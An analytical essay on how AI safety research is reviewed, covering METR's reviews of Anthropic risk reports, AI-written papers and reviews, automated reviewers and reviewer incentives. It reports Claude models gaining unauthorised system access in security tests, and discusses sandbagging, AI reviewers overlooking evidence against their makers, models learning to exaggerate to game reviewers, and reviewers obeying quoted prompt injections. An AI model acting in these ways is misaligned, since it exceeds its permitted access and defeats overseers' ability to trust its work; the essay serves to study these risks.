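AI companies publish some of the most consequential safety research themselves, in reports that assess how dangerous their models are. For example, in part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

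METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought that Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

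The public version of the report left out some examples that METR could see, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even expert readers of the public version could not have checked this. In ordinary peer review, by contrast, readers eventually see roughly the same paper as the reviewers.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal report, so METR could not check Anthropic's statements against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

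In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

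That matters most when the evaluator and the company disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Outside review can also improve a company's report, as peer review can improve a paper. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report. The second accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

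Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR has about 35 employees, shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and accepts free use of the companies' models for research. Anthropic can also end METR's access. The post is a polemic, and some of its allegations about funding are speculative, but METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

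METR's public criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that METR provides some check on the company, but it doesn't show that a more distant evaluator would have reached the same conclusions. The harder problem is that METR depends on Anthropic for access, which the company could refuse after an unfavorable review. An author can't dismiss a conference reviewer in this way.

### AI-written text at an interpretability workshop

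The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at large machine learning conferences, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and, seven months later, 801 in 2026. The program chairs are experts in the subject, but they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

To find out how much of this text came from AI, the chairs ran every submission and review through the detector Pangram. They divided each text into passages and calculated the share that Pangram flagged, with the same thresholds that NeurIPS had used for its position papers. This share measures only the wording, so a paper with no flagged text could still describe experiments that an AI designed and ran.

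Over 90% of the papers the workshop selected as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written. Papers with more flagged text were less likely to be accepted, and the rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most.

For the desk-rejected papers, this result partly follows from how the chairs screened submissions. They used Pangram to decide which abstracts to inspect and ran a separate check for invented references. They then looked at every flagged paper themselves and desk-rejected 59 that had incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabrications. Reviewers may also have marked some papers down simply for sounding like AI.

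Single-author papers also rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share of submissions whose first author had another first-author paper at the same workshop rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Papers in both groups contained more AI-generated text than average. No co-author had to read a single-author paper and agree to put their name on it, so it has had one fewer check than most papers.

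Nearly all reviews from 2024 read as human-written, but in 2026 Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-generated in half of the reviews and every passage in 17%. That 17% is close to the share it had classed as fully AI-generated at ICLR 2026.

Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from reviews that Pangram confidently classed as AI-generated, and 3.08 from human-written reviews. The chairs could compare both kinds of review on 24 of these papers, and the AI-generated reviews scored the same paper 1.38 points higher on average. If one of a paper's three reviews is higher by that amount, the paper's average score rises by almost half a point.

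This could mean that AI reviewers prefer AI text, or only that they are lenient towards weak papers in general, as Sharma, Joachims and Dean found at ICLR. Testing which explanation is right would require human-written papers of the same quality that also received both kinds of review.

The chairs suggest publishing author names for every submission after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. They had asked for permission to print abstracts with high AI scores as examples, and nearly all the authors refused. This is a small sign that these authors still care about their reputations, so the threat of publicity might work.

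### A journal that pays its reviewers

The Alignment journal first invited selected authors to submit papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Eight senior editors make its scholarly decisions. Some of its editors and advisers work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it will need firm rules on conflicts of interest, which its early plans did not settle.

The journal expects to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper, hoping they will read closely and respond quickly. One proposed scheme would pay $100 plus $20 per page, and double this for an excellent review. Reviewers would earn another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. The founders consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to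 $200,000 to produce.

The founders tried a simpler version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Including other costs, review came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to follow up after the conference. The founders see this as a possible reason to pay for the whole exchange, not just the first report.

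The trial can't show that the money helped, because it had no unpaid group for comparison and the conference's deadlines would have hurried reviewers anyway. The founders described these results before paying the reviewers or asking for their views on the payments. Prompt reports are also not evidence that reviewers found more errors.

ODYSSEY also tested *reviewer abstracts*, which are public summaries that explain a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work to potential readers. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing one. The founders argue that a venue wastes most of a reviewer's effort if the public only learns that the paper was accepted.

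For example, a theoretical paper by Aryeh Brill describes general capabilities emerging abruptly once an AI model reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the mathematical model learns, and that the paper does not explain why so many general circuits suddenly appear. A reader who saw only the author's abstract could easily have missed both points.

The founders had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over these abstracts, but there was little conflict. Authors may withdraw a paper if they and the reviewers can't agree on the wording, which might tempt some reviewers to soften their criticism. Reviewers also can't warn readers about errors they missed.

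The Alignment journal lets authors and reviewers use LLMs as they like, but holds them responsible for what they submit. When AI causes problems, the journal prefers to change people's incentives rather than restrict the tools. Its own tools are meant to do things that participants can't easily do for themselves, except for the first screening of submissions.

For that screening, the journal is building an AI system to look for problems that an editor can confidently confirm after reading a paragraph or two of the paper, such as a factual error, a mathematical mistake or a missing standard counterargument. If the system proves accurate, the journal may send flagged papers straight back to their authors, who could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems.

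This design should catch many false alarms before they do harm. It helps less with errors that the AI misses and with flaws that take more than two paragraphs to demonstrate. For those, the journal relies on its reviewers, who will get a specialised AI report only after filing their own reviews.

Reviewers will know who wrote each paper, because the founders think preprints and LLMs have made anonymity unworkable. This could be harmful in a small field with a few famous names. Seeing a Nobel laureate's name was enough to make reviewers much kinder to the finance paper.

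The journal will also exclude much safety research. It seeks claims that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared, and will normally reject tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies without a theoretical advance. It welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. But a company's risk report or a routine safety test of a new model would probably fall outside its scope, although either may influence decisions more directly than a theorem does.

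### When AI writes the paper and judges it

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs machine learning experiments, writes papers about them and reviews those papers. Its automated reviewer writes five reviews of a paper, then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept it.

The validation compared the reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which may have been in the model's training data, and on a second set from 2025 that could not have been. The table shows the results for the second set, alongside figures for human reviewers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

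| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted papers that it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected papers that it also rejected | 83% | 48% |
| Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | 66% | 66% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as humans, which is true on average, but it makes the opposite kind of error. Humans rejected about half of the papers that another committee had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

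At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, a reviewer with these error rates would accept about 62%, and the conference would have accepted only 43% of those papers. A reviewer with the human error rates would accept 27%, and the conference would have accepted 57% of those. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers came from different conferences. The figures also don't measure whether the papers were correct.

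The team also tested the AI Scientist on human reviewers by submitting three of its papers, with the organisers' permission, to a 2025 ICLR workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked out. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted. The team withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three.

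The workshop set a low bar, accepting 70% of submissions. If each of three papers had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. People had also picked the most promising ideas and results at each stage. The team itself judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

The AI Scientist used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to how well AI can do research now. Its speed and cost may matter more. It produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. The Alignment journal expects to spend about 20 times as much to review a paper.

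LLMs conduct and write all of the studies in *Mirror*, a journal about how LLMs work from an organisation called the Machine Institute. Its rationale, as quoted in The Living Library's *Mirror*, is that research that makes AI more capable is rapidly being automated, and research on understanding AI could fall behind if it stays at human speed. That is a good reason to automate some interpretability research, but a journal like this is only useful if readers can trust its results. If LLMs also decide what to publish, a mistake that the models share could pass from the experiment to the paper to the review without anyone noticing.

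### What happens when a system optimises for a flawed reviewer

Lu and colleagues used their automated reviewer to compare versions of the AI Scientist and found that newer models and more computing time both led to higher scores. Some of that improvement is surely real, but a paper's score can also rise because the reviewer's mistakes favor it, and we can't tell which has happened from the score alone.

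Suppose a system writes many drafts and keeps the one that an AI reviewer scores highest. Each score is the draft's true quality, with variance *q*², plus an independent error, with variance *e*². If both follow a bell curve, the share of the winning draft's lead that reflects real quality is on average

*q*²/(*q*² + *e*²)

If the variance in the drafts' quality equals the variance in the reviewer's errors, half of the winning draft's lead in score comes from better quality and half from reviewer error. Choosing among more drafts still produces a better paper, but it also increases how much the reviewer overrates the winner.

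The outcome is worse if a few drafts exploit a serious blind spot in the reviewer. Suppose that one draft in 100 contains an invented result that the reviewer doesn't notice, and that such a draft always gets the top score. If the system writes 10 drafts, the chance that the winner is fraudulent is about 10%. With 100 drafts it is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. Writing more drafts then makes the final paper less trustworthy while its score keeps rising.

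A model trained to earn high scores from AI reviewers could learn to exploit their blind spots every time. In *BadScientist*, AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers most often when the papers claimed extraordinary improvements, so a model trained on such reviews could learn to exaggerate. Averaging five reviews from the same LLM would not remove the blind spots they share.

A better safeguard is to check the research itself rather than the text. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argues that interpretability suits automated researchers because its experiments run entirely on computers and can test causes directly. He thinks the bottleneck moved in 2025 from running these experiments to reviewing and trusting them. His system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an automated researcher followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether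 the findings generalise. Good writing can't make a result reproduce, but a result that reproduces may still not support the conclusion drawn from it.

### Can a model judge findings about itself?

An AI reviewer of safety research may have to assess a paper about itself. For example, a human reviewer might ask Claude to assess a study reporting that Claude deceives its users. A venue would hesitate to give that paper to an Anthropic employee, and there is a similar case against giving it to Anthropic's model.

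Companies already use models in this way outside peer review. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's own review of the company's misalignment assessment. Anthropic has also used AI to search for misconduct by Claude. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An AI-run search of about 141,000 records found three of them. The fourth was in a set of records that the search missed and that staff came across in August while assembling files for METR.

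The company then searched about 481 million records. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

None of this is evidence that Claude covered for itself. The first search failed because it missed a whole set of relevant records, and Claude found all four incidents in the second search. But those four were already known, so finding them does not show how many unknown incidents the search would have caught. Outsiders could test that by planting records of invented incidents, much as researchers plant flaws in papers.

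Self-interest could distort an AI review in at least two ways. Training might make a model too favourable towards its maker, and a misaligned model might deliberately overlook evidence against itself. For paper reviews, both are inferences without direct evidence. Anthropic's report considers a related danger, diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks.

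Researchers could easily test whether models are biased against papers that criticize their makers. They could take a paper about flaws in one company's model, change only the names of the model and company, and ask models from several companies to review both versions. If each model reviewed the version about a competitor more favorably, venues would have a reason not to use it to review papers about its own maker. Using a competitor's model would avoid that conflict but could create the opposite one, and different companies' models still tend to make some of the same mistakes.

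### Papers that have to quote the attack

Papers on prompt injection usually print examples of the attacks, so they may contain the sentences that a venue's filter looks for. Filters could therefore flag these papers by mistake often enough to matter, but this is an inference, since there is no direct evidence of how often it happens.

Suppose that 1% of ICML's 24,661 submissions openly quoted a prompt injection and that one in 650 concealed one, which is roughly the rate among the papers ICML accepted in 2025. A filter that searched only for suspicious phrases would flag about 285 papers, 247 of which had only quoted an injection openly. ICML can reject all of an author's submissions over a concealed prompt, so penalizing flagged papers automatically would be reckless. Software that also checks whether a reader can see the words, as Murray's does, should clear most of the papers that quote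 injections openly, and a person can check the rest.

An AI reviewer might obey a request for a perfect or low score that a security paper visibly quotes as an example, even though the author did not intend to cheat. Quotation marks and the surrounding discussion may prevent this. Researchers could test this by replacing the quoted prompts in some security papers with descriptions and comparing the scores.

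A model might also refuse to review such a paper. Anthropic releases its models with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. If these safeguards ever blocked a request to check the details of an attack, the venue would lose its AI review of a paper for which technical checking is especially valuable.

### When false reassurance costs more than a lost paper

In most fields, a venue may treat accepting a wrong paper and rejecting a right one as about equally bad. In safety research, accepting a wrong paper can be worse, because a paper that wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may lead someone to release that system, while a good paper that one venue rejects can usually appear elsewhere. This argument doesn't depend on an experiment, but the size of the harm in each case is a guess.

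Let *p* be the probability that a reassuring paper is wrong, *F* the cost of accepting it if it is wrong, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is right. Accepting the paper is the better choice only if *pF* is less than (1 − *p*)*R*, or in other words if

*p* < *R*/(*R* + *F*)

If accepting a wrong paper does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the venue should accept any paper that is more likely right than wrong. If the false reassurance from a wrong paper does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the venue should accept only papers with less than about a 9% chance of being wrong.

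This changes how the AI Scientist's reviewer compares with humans. Suppose there are 100 reassuring papers that are wrong and 100 that are right, and each kind of reviewer misjudges correctness as often as it disagreed with the conferences' decisions.

| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong papers accepted | 17 | 52 |
| Right papers rejected | 52 | 17 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 69 | 69 |
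| Total cost if accepting a wrong paper costs 10 | 222 | 537 |

Two reviewers with the same balanced accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much harm their mistakes do. Some newer models are far harsher, so AI reviewers will not necessarily all make the more harmful mistake. A venue would have to measure both error rates for the model it uses.

Assurances about AI systems are sometimes too confident. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, Anthropic retroactively revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks in its August report after discovering that one of its classifiers (automated filters) had had a gap for eleven months. Anyone who relied on the earlier assessment during that time would have thought the safeguard was stronger than it was, although the gap doesn't mean that anyone exploited it.

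Venues should demand more evidence for claims that a system is safe and be slower to dismiss warnings, rather than reject more safety papers across the board. Rejecting a paper that correctly warns that a system is dangerous can leave people with the same false confidence as accepting an incorrect claim that it is safe. Venues still can't accept every warning, because frequent false warnings would make true ones easier to ignore.

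Rejection also offers less protection than the calculation assumes, because a rejected paper often stays online as a preprint, where a company or government can still cite it. Readers would be better protected if they could see why the reviewers objected. Under the Alignment journal's tentative rules, reviewers of a rejected paper may adapt their comments and post them publicly, but they don't have to.
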